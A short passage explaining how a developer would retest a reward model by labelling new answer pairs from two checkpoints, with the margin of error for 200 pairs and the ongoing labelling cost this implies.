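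To retest the reward model, a developer has to label new pairs of answers, ideally with one answer from each of the two checkpoints being compared. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of around 75 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test can detect a large fall in accuracy but not a small one. The developer would then still be paying for labels throughout training, and could use the same labels to correct the reward scores directly.
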